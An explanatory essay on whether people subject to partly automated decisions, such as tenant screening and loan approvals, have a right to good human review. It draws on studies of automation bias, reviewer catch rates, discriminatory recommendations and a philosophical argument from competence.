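# Rights over the quality of human review in partly automated decisions

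## The position of the person being decided about

Many organisations now make partly automated decisions about people. A computer system produces a score, flag or recommendation, and a human reviewer looks at it before or after it takes effect. Lenders, employers, insurers, benefit offices, landlords and companies that run online accounts work this way. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system and employs the reviewer. The decision recipient is the person the decision is about, who lives with its effects.

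The reviewer is there at least partly to protect the recipient. Whether that works depends on review quality, meaning how well the review corrects wrong outputs, leaves right ones alone and attends to the evidence in the case. The recipient usually sees only a letter, which can be the same whether the reviewer spent half an hour on the file or clicked "approve" without opening it. Legislators, courts and philosophers have therefore begun to ask whether the deployer owes the recipient a good review, and how anyone could enforce such a duty.

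### A refused lease renewal

Suppose a tenant in a US city has rented the same flat for six years. Her landlord, a company with several thousand flats, buys a score from a screening firm for every tenant whose lease is about to end. The firm scores tenants from 0 to 100 and marks anyone below 60 "do not renew". She scores 52. An employee in the leasing office opens her case and confirms the recommendation. The company then writes to tell her that it has decided not to renew her lease after "an assessment and a review by our team".

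This tenant is fictional, but there are similar real cases. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI + Tenant Screening*, the screening company SafeRent scored an applicant named Mary Louis too low for a flat, although she had a recommendation from her landlord of 17 years, a housing voucher and a cosigner with a high credit score. She had to take a more expensive flat. Most of the evidence on tenant screening concerns applicants, and a renewal may go differently because the landlord already knows how the tenant has paid.

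The tenant's case moves from data to machine output, then to a reviewer, a decision, a notice and a challenge, and she controls very little of this process. The screening firm chooses the data, though the tenant supplies a few facts. Landlords used to receive raw credit, criminal and eviction records and read them themselves. *Screened Out of Housing* (2024), a study by the US campaign group TechEquity, describes newer products that add market data, social media profiles and the outcomes of other renters. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US federal law, lets the tenant correct inaccurate or incomplete entries in her report, but the firm often withholds the inputs behind a score.

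The firm also builds the scoring model. The landlord can set a cut-off or adjust some filters, but how much they can change depends on the product. *The Discriminatory Impacts of AI-Powered Tenant Screening Programs* looks at CrimSAFE, a criminal-records tool that puts some traffic accidents in the same category as vandalism. A landlord who wants to keep out vandals has to keep out people with those accidents on their records as well, or else reject the tool's recommendation case by case.

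The reviewer's job is to reject a faulty recommendation, but the landlord controls the conditions of that job. The landlord chooses and trains the employee, sets how many cases he clears in a day and decides what appears on his screen. Most products provide a fuller report with the recommendation, but *Digital Denials*, a report by the National Consumer Law Center, points out that landlords sometimes receive only the score or recommendation. The employee then has nothing to check it against.

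Formally, the landlord then decides. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that reviewers often lack real authority to depart from what a system suggests. They may fear the consequences of overriding a system that later proves right, or feel unqualified to question its output. The employee's click may therefore amount to a nominal review, in which a human signs off without examining the case. TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing Update* (2025) pooled answers from 600 landlords in California, Georgia and North Carolina. It found that 60% received reports with an AI-generated score or recommendation, and 36.5% followed the recommendation without further review. The latter share was 38.9% among landlords with one to four units and 33.5% among the rest. Only 100 landlords answered in each of Georgia and North Carolina,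 and TechEquity asks for caution with those results.

The landlord also writes the notice and chooses how much to put in it. The tenant acts first only at the last step, the challenge, where she has to deal with two organisations. The screening firm can correct its data and the landlord can reconsider, but a corrected report does not by itself reopen the landlord's decision. To write to the firm, she has to know which one it was, and only 3% of the roughly 2,200 tenants TechEquity asked could name it. The rest left the answer blank or gave the name of their landlord or property manager.

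### Where the human stands

A human can enter this chain at several points. The EDPS mentions the design of the system, monitoring while it runs, and audits after the decision. Someone who helps design a scoring system never looks at this tenant's case, so the useful division for the tenant is between approval beforehand, reconsideration on request, and checks on samples.

In prior approval, a reviewer confirms or changes the output before it takes effect, as the employee in the leasing office does. The EDPS considers this potentially the most consequential stage for human oversight, because the reviewer can still stop a wrong output before it harms anyone.

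A second review happens when the recipient asks for one after an adverse decision. Her case is then reconsidered, perhaps with documents that the first reviewer never had. But she has to know that she can ask, and do so before the deadline, while she is already looking for somewhere to live.

In a sample check, someone checks a batch of finished cases for errors. The tenant does not start it and will probably never hear of it. A sample check can expose an employee who confirms everything, which neither of the other arrangements reliably does. However, it mostly benefits later tenants unless the landlord reopens old cases.

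These arrangements cover very different numbers of tenants. Suppose 1,000 leases end in a year and the screening firm flags 100 of them. Prior approval covers all 100. If eight tenants ask for a second review, it covers only those eight, who may not include the people the firm scored wrongly. An auditor who checks 20 of the flagged cases at random has a one in five chance of drawing this tenant's file. A landlord with any one of these arrangements can truthfully say that humans review its decisions.

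### How common these decisions are, and how people regard them

Nobody has a good count of partly automated decisions, because official surveys tend to ask about decisions with no human involved. The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), which covered 4,450 businesses, asked about tools that "make decisions automatically without human involvement", so the landlord in the example would correctly answer "no". Of the businesses that handled digitised data and used AI, 5% had such tools, as did 8% of the large ones. That is about 2% of all businesses with digitised data, since 41% of them used AI.

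The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has run into the same gap. Its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, attributes the low figures to organisations keeping some human involvement and classing their systems as "decision support". Finance gives a better idea of the scale. According to Bank of England figures for 2024 cited in the draft, 75% of UK financial firms used AI, 55% of the applications involved automated decision-making, and only 2% of those decision-making uses were fully autonomous. Most of the rest presumably involved a person at some point. In the public sector, the government's register of algorithmic tools listed more than 100 systems by November 2025.

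The ICO also reports that 84% of UK organisations that had adopted AI said they check its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. This looks much better than the landlords' record, but the figures are self-reported and cover every kind of AI use, including uses that involve no decisions about people.

In *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), a tracker survey by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), 91% of telephone respondents worried about computers making important decisions without human input. The same draft applies this figure to all UK adults, which the survey does not support. The telephone group consisted of 200 people with very low digital engagement. To qualify, they had to agree with at least three of five statements such as "I don't tend to use email", and about half were 75 or older. The survey

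 interviewed a separate, representative sample of 4,947 adults online.

The figure for adults in general is very likely lower. In the telephone group, 93% saw a risk in companies selling data for profit, compared with 54% online. Part of that difference may come from the method, since the online figure counts only people who put the item among their three greatest risks. DSIT advises caution in comparing the two samples.

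The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) is a sounder guide to general opinion. It reports a survey that the institute and the Alan Turing Institute conducted in late 2024 with a representative sample of 3,513 UK residents. In the survey, 63% were not comfortable with AI systems making decisions that affect their lives, compared with 68% among people on lower incomes. When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 65% chose procedures for appealing against its decisions. Only 8% thought accuracy was more important than an explanation.

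These questions were also about AI making the decision. The survey's closest question to partly automated decisions was about specific concerns. In welfare assessments, 60% worried about overreliance on technology at the expense of professional judgement, and 57% had the same worry about loan assessments. This worry is as much about the human in the process as about the machine. DSIT (2026), a newer and much larger survey of 30,698 people, did not ask about reviewers, but its results point in the same general direction. In that survey, 74% were concerned that information from AI might be inaccurate, and 80% wanted legislation to make AI systems safer.

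### What the tenant lacks

People can be concerned about automated decisions without knowing when one affects them. Only 18% of the Ada Lovelace Institute's respondents had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, and 24% had heard of AI that assesses loan repayment. A tenant who does not know that a machine scored her has no reason to ask about the person who checked the score.

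Even if she does know, she cannot choose the reviewer or watch him work, so she has no idea whether he had the full report, how long he looked at it, or whether he has ever overruled a score. She knows only her own case, while the landlord can look up how many tenants with scores between 50 and 55 kept their flats. The refusal forces her to leave the flat, but she can do little to avoid being screened again. More than 90% of US landlords screen applicants, according to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, and the next landlord may buy its scores from the same firm.

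Other people also depend on judgements that they cannot fully assess, and they usually have something to hold on to.

| | Choice of who judges | Sight of the work | Comparison | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Often, within the limits of an insurer or health service | Can question the doctor and usually read the record | A second opinion | Can refuse treatment |
| Litigant | No, but can object to a biased judge | Usually an open hearing and stated reasons | Published judgments in similar cases | Little for a defendant, though often an appeal |
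| Customer | Yes | Seldom, but can inspect the product | Rival offers and other buyers' reviews | Can shop elsewhere |
| Tenant in the example | No | No | No | Only into another screening |

The tenant's position is closest to a litigant's. A defendant did not pick the judge and cannot leave, and courts make up for this with open hearings, reasons and appeals. A customer gets almost no procedure and rarely needs it, because she can take her money elsewhere. The tenant lacks choice, as a litigant does, but gets almost no procedure to make up for it, like a customer.

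Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, observes that people in liberal democracies are used to standard procedures and appeals for decisions about education, welfare, work and health. He attributes this to an understanding that human decision-makers can make mistakes and are not always fair. The comparison between a tenant and a litigant is limited, however, because a court is supposed to be neutral and wields the power of the state, whereas a landlord is one party to a contract and may pursue its own interests. The fact that litigants have a protection the tenant lacks does not show that she has a right to it.

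### What it means to have a right

A right, as used here, is a claim that places a duty on someone. Wesley Hohfeld, an American jurist of the early twentieth century, insisted on pairing rights with duties because lawyers used the word "right" for several different things. "Tenants have a right to fair treatment" is too vague to apply until somebody adds who must do what, for example that the landlord must have an employee read the full report before refusing a renewal. A legal right is a claim the law recognises, while a moral right holds whether or not the law recognises it. People appeal to moral rights when they want the law to change.

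Hohfeld also separated claims from powers, which are abilities to change what others must do. A right to a second review contains both. Under that right, the landlord has a duty to review the decision only once the tenant asks, which is why it matters so much that few people know a machine took part. A right to prior approval applies even if she does nothing.

Some rights are to an outcome and others are to a procedure. Douglas distinguishes substantive fairness, which includes accuracy, proportionality and non-discrimination, from procedural fairness, which includes transparency, consistency and human oversight. Our tenant may well have no right to an outcome such as renewal, since in much of the United States a landlord can let a fixed-term lease run out without giving a reason. She can still have rights to a procedure, such as her right to correct her report.

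Whether a review was done properly is a separate question from whether its result was correct. Suppose the screening firm has confused a rental applicant with someone who has the same name and a past eviction. The landlord's employee reads the whole report and telephones the court to check, and a clerk confirms the other person's record. The employee has done everything a reasonable procedure requires, and the applicant still loses the home by mistake. Or suppose the score was right and the employee confirmed it without opening the file. The result is correct, but if the applicant had a right to a review, the landlord has breached it.

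A right to the correct outcome would protect what the tenant cares about, but it is hard to prove which outcome was correct. If the score predicts that she will fall behind on next year's rent and the landlord rejects her, nobody learns whether she would have paid. It is easier to verify that a procedure was followed, since a log can show whether the employee opened the report, but it is also easier for the employee to follow the procedure without considering the case. Review quality depends partly on procedure, because the reviewer has to attend to the evidence, and partly on results, because the reviewer has to correct wrong outputs. Those results can be measured only over many cases. A right to a good review would therefore be a right to a procedure that tends to get cases right, and it would not guarantee a correct decision in any one case.

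## What makes a human review good or bad

A right to a procedure that tends to decide cases correctly means little until someone can tell which reviews do so. EU data protection law offers limited help. It requires human involvement in certain decisions to be meaningful, but Levitina (2024) points out in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that the law sets no quality requirements for that involvement and gives the recipient of the decision no influence over it.

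A good review must correct errors, leave correct outputs alone, attend to the evidence, and be consistent, so that a colleague with the same file would usually reach the same decision. Attention to the evidence is the hardest of these to measure.

### Three reviewers and 1,000 decisions

Suppose a lender's system approves or refuses 1,000 loan applications and gets 100 of them wrong. Three reviewers each check all 1,000 decisions. Since every decision is yes or no, overriding one always reverses it.

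Reviewer A reads the files and corrects 60 of the 100 errors, but she also reverses 18 correct outputs. With the 40 errors she missed, that leaves 58 wrong decisions. Reviewer B approves everything, so all 100 errors stand. Reviewer C reverses 30% of the outputs at random without reading the files. On average, he corrects 30 errors and reverses 270 correct outputs, which leaves 340 wrong decisions.

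| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Correct outputs reversed | Wrong decisions left | Override rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 58 | 7.8% | 60% |
| B | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| C | 30 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 340 | 30% | 30% |

The catch rate is the share of the machine's wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects, and a false override is a reversal of an output that was right. The override rate is the share of all outputs that the reviewer changes, so it counts both corrections and false overrides. Deployers can calculate it without knowing which outputs were wrong, so it does not measure the quality of the review. Someone who reversed 78 outputs at random would have the same override rate as A and would leave about 162 wrong decisions. Only a rate of zero is informative by itself, because it shows that the reviewer corrected nothing.

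C is the worst of the three overall, but an applicant whom the machine wrongly refused should prefer him to B, because she has a 30% chance of a reversal with C and none with B. C's reversals also harm other people, including applicants he refuses after the machine rightly approved them. If C handled only requests for a second review, he would see only refusals and could not take a loan away from anyone. His mistakes would then mainly harm the lender, which would make loans it had good reason to refuse. The total number of wrong decisions doesn't show this difference, so it makes sense to count wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals separately.

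The same arithmetic works for any reviewer. Let *e* be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer reverses. After the review, the share of decisions that are still wrong is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

With A reviewing, the error rate is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.058, or 58 in 1,000. Review improves on the machine only if *ce*, the share of decisions in which the reviewer corrects an error, is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*, the share in which the reviewer overturns a correct decision. At a 10% machine error rate, *c* has to be more than nine times *f*. A meets this condition because her *c* of 60% is 30 times her *f* of 2%. C's two rates are equal, as they are for anyone who guesses, so he would help only if the machine were wrong more than half the time.

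If the lender buys a better system that errs in 1% of cases and A's rates stay the same, she would leave 2.4% of decisions wrong, more than twice as many as the machine alone. At those rates, her review adds more errors than it removes once the machine's error rate falls below about 3.2%. In practice her rates would probably change, since the remaining errors may be harder to spot. Either way, a deployer that found her review useful with the old system would have to test her again with the new one.

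### Consistency and attention to the evidence

Nobody can tell from A's numbers whether a colleague would have caught the same 60 errors. Suppose a colleague has identical rates and the two make their mistakes independently. If both review all 1,000 cases, they will agree on about 92% of them, but most of that agreement comes from the 900 cases the machine got right. They will agree on only about 52 of the 100 cases it got wrong. In the other 48, the applicant's result would depend on which of them reviewed the case. Real reviewers probably agree somewhat more, because some errors are obvious to everyone.

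Agreement can also be worthless, since two copies of reviewer B would agree on everything. The same problem arises when a deployer checks one model against another. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had eight configurations of the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the UK Prime Minister into policy topics. On 191 questions, all eight chose the same topic, but the human coders had chosen a different one.

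Considering each person's evidence matters even when a reviewer's overall results look good. A leasing employee could reverse every refusal with a score above 55 and perhaps catch a decent share of the wrongful refusals without opening a file. That would not help a tenant whose score of 40 is based on somebody else's eviction record. A reviewer who considers her evidence would change the decision after seeing a document that proves the mix-up. A deployer could test for this by giving reviewers the same file with and without that document.

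The time a reviewer spends on each case is easier to record, but it is a poor measure of review quality. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked figures that supposedly came from an AI system. They spent an average of 55 seconds both on the items they got right and on those they got wrong. In the researchers' statistical model, workers who took longer over the whole task missed fewer errors but also overrode more correct figures.

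All of these measures except consistency require someone to know the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) uses hiring to show how difficult that can be. A firm may design a hiring system to meet one statistical definition of fairness, while EU non-discrimination law relies more on context and the judgement of courts. A reviewer who departs from the system's output could therefore be wrong by the firm's standard but right in law. The right answer is easier to know when it depends on a fact, such as whose eviction it was. A deployer can also plant test cases whose answers it already knows.

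### What reviewers do when the machine is wrong

Legislators relied on human review well before there was much evidence that it worked. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasized human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green compared these policies with research on how people work with algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight the policies describe.

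Part of his evidence concerned automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Police officers in London, for instance, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. He also found that people tend to override in the wrong cases. US judges often rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were frequently harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. This second finding is serious for yes-or-no decisions, because a reviewer whose overrides are mostly wrong adds more errors than she removes.

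Green argued that such policies fail to help and also do harm, because they make a faulty system look safe to adopt and shift the blame for its errors onto junior staff. He wanted agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of human review works before they use the algorithm. His sources included an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened reports of child neglect overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Green also left open how far better design could improve reviewers' performance.

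More recent experiments give a better idea of how much reviewers miss, and some of the worst results come from medicine. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggested ratings from an AI system, which were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. According to the summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers gave incorrect ratings in more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions.

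In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, medical experts gave up a correct judgement because of a wrong AI suggestion in 38 of 560 assessments made with AI advice, or about 7%. They also corrected 29 of their own errors because of good advice, so the changes did slightly more harm than good. The 7% is not comparable with the much higher mammogram figures, because it is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. The experts had also made their own estimate before seeing the AI's advice, a step that Green lists among the more promising designs.

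A good reviewer accepts correct advice as well as resisting wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the US public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Among the public, 9.0% followed incorrect advice from an AI system, compared with 3.9% of the cadets. But the cadets were apparently no more willing than the public to follow correct advice.

Reviewers also catch some kinds of error much more often than others. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study checked an AI's greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. They caught 82% of the errors where a digit was wrong, about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. The participants were not specialists, so trained accountants might do better. Still, a single catch rate for a whole office could hide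 a category of errors that its reviewers almost never notice.

Green doubted that it helps to tell the reviewer why the machine reached its answer, though this is a popular remedy. A 2021 experiment described by the EDPS supports him. The 220 clinicians in it chose antidepressant treatments less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, readable explanation. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness made decisions fairer in an experiment on parole. Both results may be right, because fairer decisions are not necessarily more accurate.

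### Discriminatory recommendations

A discriminatory system is harder to catch because each of its recommendations may look reasonable. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the US screened CVs for 16 occupations. In each round, they had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two from one other racial group. The fifth mainly disguised the study's purpose. Each participant did one round without AI and three with simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured one group.

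In the study described in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants showed no significant racial preference without AI or with neutral recommendations. When the system recommended only one group for high-status jobs, they favoured that group about 90% of the time, whichever group it was. When the recommendations were moderately biased, the rates at which they chose each group did not differ significantly from the system's. Even some people who rated the recommendations as poor followed them. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, said people accept AI bias "unless bias is obvious", but participants usually followed the system even when it recommended only one group, which is a very obvious bias.

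Most participants were not recruiters, and the researchers discarded about a third of the rounds, partly because of an error in how often the system had recommended each group. Still, their design shows why this failure is hard to detect. The four main candidates were about equally good, so a reviewer could have justified any single choice. The discrimination appeared only when the researchers compared many choices.

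The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) tested people who make such decisions for a living. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, first had 528 members of the public do two paid tasks. In one, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the other, they received a loan, which tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then used personal characteristics to train models that predicted who would do well. The "generic" models included gender and nationality, and the "fair" models left them out.

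They then recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants 12 times, with recommendations from the generic system, recommendations from the fair one, or no AI. The professionals earned money based on how well one of their chosen applicants had actually performed.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate. They did not follow either system closely. Even when the system rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, and most of them would have earned more by always following the system. Gaudeul and colleagues see this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, and report no automation bias.

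This weak influence still changed who lost out. Professionals without AI favoured women. The generic system preferred men, and professionals who used it discriminated against women. It also pushed their choices against Italians. The fair system removed the gender bias, but professionals who used it still tended to prefer applicants from their own country.

The rates of 90% and 55% measure different things, and the experiments differ in too many ways for an average to be useful. Differences between the candidate pools may explain part of the gap. Wilson's candidates were about equally qualified, so little besides the recommendation distinguished them, while the JRC's applicants also differed in education, income and interview score. Reviewers may rely on a machine most when the rest of the file doesn't favour either decision, which is also when a borderline applicant most needs an independent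 judgement.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters can look at an AI system's suggested candidates before searching a CV database themselves. Recruiters working alone produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and recruiters who looked at the suggestions first produced the fairest lists. The recruiters chose when to use the suggestions, often according to how hard the job seemed, so the AI may not have caused the improvement. The study measured gender balance among qualified candidates and did not test whether the recruiters picked the best people. But these recruiters could add candidates the system had missed, which let them contribute much more than a reviewer who can only approve or reject.

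### Humans deciding alone

Even if machines mislead reviewers, people may not decide better without them. In the JRC experiment, the professionals who had no AI also discriminated, and asylum decisions give a stronger reason for doubt.

In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag examined US asylum decisions, including about 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another granted it to 88%. Differences in the cases could explain some variation, but they are very unlikely to explain a gap that large. The researchers also found that female judges granted asylum considerably more often than male judges.

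None of these judges used an algorithm's score. They had legal training and could question the applicant in person, so they were far better equipped than the leasing employee in the tenant's case. The study cannot show which judge was right, because nobody had an independent list of who deserved asylum. But if two judges disagree that widely about similar cases, at least one must be deciding many of those cases wrongly.

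A second human review can therefore add a new element of chance, because the result may depend on who does it. It is fair to compare a partly automated decision with what people would have decided without the machine, including their inconsistency. A machine might make an office more uniform, since every reviewer starts from the same output. But if that output is wrong, reviewers who defer to it will all repeat the mistake, and a tenant who asks for a different one of them will gain nothing.

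### Why reviews go wrong

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Deployers control much of this, so poor review often results from how they organise the work.

Time is the most obvious constraint. An employee who has to clear 200 cases in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and some US insurance doctors have signed off denials in seconds. Nobody can read a long file that quickly. Once reviewers have enough time to read the file, the effect of more time is less clear, and it is of little use if they have nothing more to read. In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not change how often experts abandoned a correct judgement, but it made the resulting errors larger. Wilson and colleagues gave everyone the same four minutes,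 so their results cannot show whether more time would have helped.

That is the position of landlords' employees who receive only a score. It also bears on Green's deepest objection to human review, which he takes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Organisations adopt a machine because it judges better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its judgement. The objection is strong if both have the same data, but much weaker if the reviewer has evidence that the machine lacks. An employee who telephones a court about an eviction record only needs to find out that it belongs to someone else, which she can do without predicting rent arrears better than the model does.

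Reviewers also need to know when to override the algorithm. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers were allowed to change the category, but the EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A low override rate in such an office would not show that the algorithm was accurate.

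Managers can also set targets that discourage careful review. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, performance targets prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without a proper review. More training would not have fixed this, because the employees were doing what their managers asked.

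The pressure can be implicit. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the JRC's longer account of its experiment, describes interviews with some of the professionals, who generally put their employer's perspective ahead of challenging its norms. They also complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well, so a reviewer in that position can repeat the same error for years.

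Small differences in effort also matter. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to enter the right figure whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong. This group marked fewer figures as wrong, so they missed more errors but also made fewer false overrides. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% in the other group, and the difference disappeared in the fuller statistical analysis. Allegheny County also makes overriding the machine more work than agreeing with it, by requiring a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. These rules probably suppress good overrides along with bad ones. They may do more good than harm when the machine is very accurate and false overrides are the greater danger, but the harm falls on the people whom the machine got wrong.

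Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%, but it made no meaningful difference. The bonus was small and most people could not win it, so the experiment is weak evidence about serious financial incentives for reviewers. It may also be that the participants were already trying but did not understand the harder items.

Finally, a reviewer cannot correct an error that never reaches her. Many deployers send only some outputs to a human, for example those with a low confidence score. Suppose half of the lender's 100 errors reach Reviewer A under this rule. She would catch 60% of those, or 30, which is no more than C corrects by reversing outputs at random. The lender could still truthfully report her catch rate as 60%.

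Technical choices that look minor can affect who gets a human review. In Yorke's experiment, eight configurations of GPT-4o had almost the same accuracy, between 68.2% and 70.3%. Yorke then applied the same rule to all of them, referring any output with a score below 0.99 to a human. The rule flagged 0.9% of outputs under one configuration and 41.0% under another. Some of this difference came from how the software extracted the scores, and no one carried out the reviews. But a public body could choose a configuration without realising that it had also determined how many people would get a human review.

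Reviewers can catch more errors if they also check cases the AI did not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of payment errors in SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. In its main scenario, the AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and reviewers correct 80% of those, so they fix 64% of the detectable errors. The AI cannot detect other types of error at all. When reviewers corrected only 60% of the flagged errors, 17 jurisdictions met the simulation's target through AI-flagged review alone, and 24 met it when agencies added ordinary review, which can find errors in unflagged cases.

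## Whether anyone has a moral right to a good review

A lender's system recommends refusing loans to two applicants, Nina and Paul. Both already owe so much that they could not keep up the repayments, so both refusals are correct. One employee spends 20 minutes on Nina's file, compares her payslips with her bank statements and confirms the recommendation. Another employee confirms the recommendation on Paul without opening his file, and does the same for 40 other applicants that morning. Nina and Paul get the same letter.

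If the lender's letter to Paul says "our team has reviewed your application", the lender has misled him, and he can complain about that whatever he thinks about reviews. But the lender could fix this by deleting the sentence. To separate this complaint from the question of whether the lender owed Paul a good review, suppose the letter says only that his application was unsuccessful.

If the lender did not wrong Paul, review matters only because it prevents incorrect decisions. Only people whom the machine judged incorrectly and the reviewer failed to help have a complaint, so a lender with a near-perfect machine could dismiss its reviewers and wrong almost nobody. If the lender did wrong Paul, it owed him something besides a correct decision, and a better machine might not provide it. Anyone who takes this view has to explain what the lender owed him, and what he should get to make up for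 not receiving it, given that a proper review would refuse him again.

An answer in between is that the lender was perhaps careless towards Paul even though its refusal was correct. When the employee clicked, nobody at the lender knew the refusal was correct, and the file might have held a payslip showing that the machine had his income wrong. A driver who runs a red light is careless in the same way towards the people crossing, even if she hits no one. How careless the lender was depends on how often the machine errs. The carelessness is serious if it errs in one case in ten, but hardly matters if it errs in one in 100,000.

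### The argument from competence

The philosopher Jason Brennan developed an argument about elections that bears directly on Paul's case. Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, concludes that states should deny the vote to badly incompetent citizens. Most democratic theorists reject this, but his premises about other decision-makers can be true even if he is wrong about voters. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

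1. Some people can take away others' life, liberty or property, or seriously change their prospects, and can use force to do it.
2. It is unjust for them to do this incompetently or in a morally unreasonable way, even if they happen to reach the right result.
3. Juries, officials and voters all hold this kind of power.
4. Those under their power therefore have a right to competent and morally reasonable decisions.

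The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which Brennan supports with three imaginary juries. The first ignores the trial and convicts anyway. The second listens but convicts because of bizarre conspiracy theories. The third convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. In Brennan's view, the government may not knowingly enforce any of these verdicts, and the defendant has no duty to accept them. The defendant may well be guilty, but the jury exposed him to a serious risk he did not choose. Brennan compares this to a doctor who prescribes whatever drug a witch doctor reads in a bowl of alphabet soup, which is wrong even if it turns out to be the right drug.

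The principle applies to each decision separately. If a jury decides many cases well and one carelessly, the government cannot answer the defendant in the careless case by pointing to the jury's record. Likewise, a lender could not answer an applicant whose file nobody opened by saying that its reviewers catch 60% of errors. The principle requires good faith as well as skill, so a reviewer who reads a file closely and then refuses the applicant because of her religion has breached it.

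Paul's reviewer seems much like the inattentive jury, but the jury was guessing, while the reviewer passed on the output of a machine that may be right 90% or 99% of the time. If careless decisions are unjust because they are risky, we should consider the risk of the whole process. A very accurate machine whose output a human rubber-stamps may be safer than a mediocre reviewer who reads every file. On Brennan's reasoning, rubber-stamping is therefore unjust mainly when the machine is too unreliable to go unchecked and a proper review would have made the decision safer. In the earlier example, Reviewer A made the lender's decisions safer when its system erred in 10% of cases, so rubber-stamping would have exposed applicants to a risk that the lender could have reduced. With the more accurate system, her review would have increased the risk.

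Brennan applies the principle to police officers, judges and bureaucrats, so it also covers a reviewer in a benefits office, at least when the stakes are high. The staff who approved Robodebt notices, for example, were helping the state take money from people who could not opt out.

In some ways the argument fits reviewers better than voters. David Estlund, the philosopher to whom Brennan mainly responds, accepts that some citizens know more about politics than others, but argues that reasonable people will never agree on where to draw the line between competent and incompetent voters, and that a state may not distribute power on a basis that some of them can reasonably reject. Nobody has a comparable claim to work as a reviewer. Employers already choose whom to hire, and testing a few dozen employees costs far less than testing an electorate. Reasonable people may disagree about the details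 of a competent loan review, but few would deny that the reviewer has to open the file.

Reviewers presumably owe more competence in some decisions than in others. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* holds that the competence voters need depends on how much is at stake in the vote. By the same standard, a reviewer should take much more care before ending a tenancy than before withholding a shop discount.

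It is less clear whether a competent machine could meet Brennan's standard without any human. He writes about competent people, which suggests that it could not, but his reason is to avoid undue risk, which a machine can do. On that reasoning, an office with incompetent reviewers might meet the standard by training them, replacing them or, if the machine were good enough, doing without them.

The argument is hardest to extend to private firms, because Brennan limits it to decisions that people impose by force. A borrower can try another lender, and the one that refuses her takes away nothing she already had. Force does back some private decisions, since a landlord can ask a court to evict the tenant with the score of 52 if she stays on after her lease ends. But courts back every contract and property right in this way, so if that were enough to bring a decision under the argument, even choosing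 a flatmate would count as an exercise of political power.

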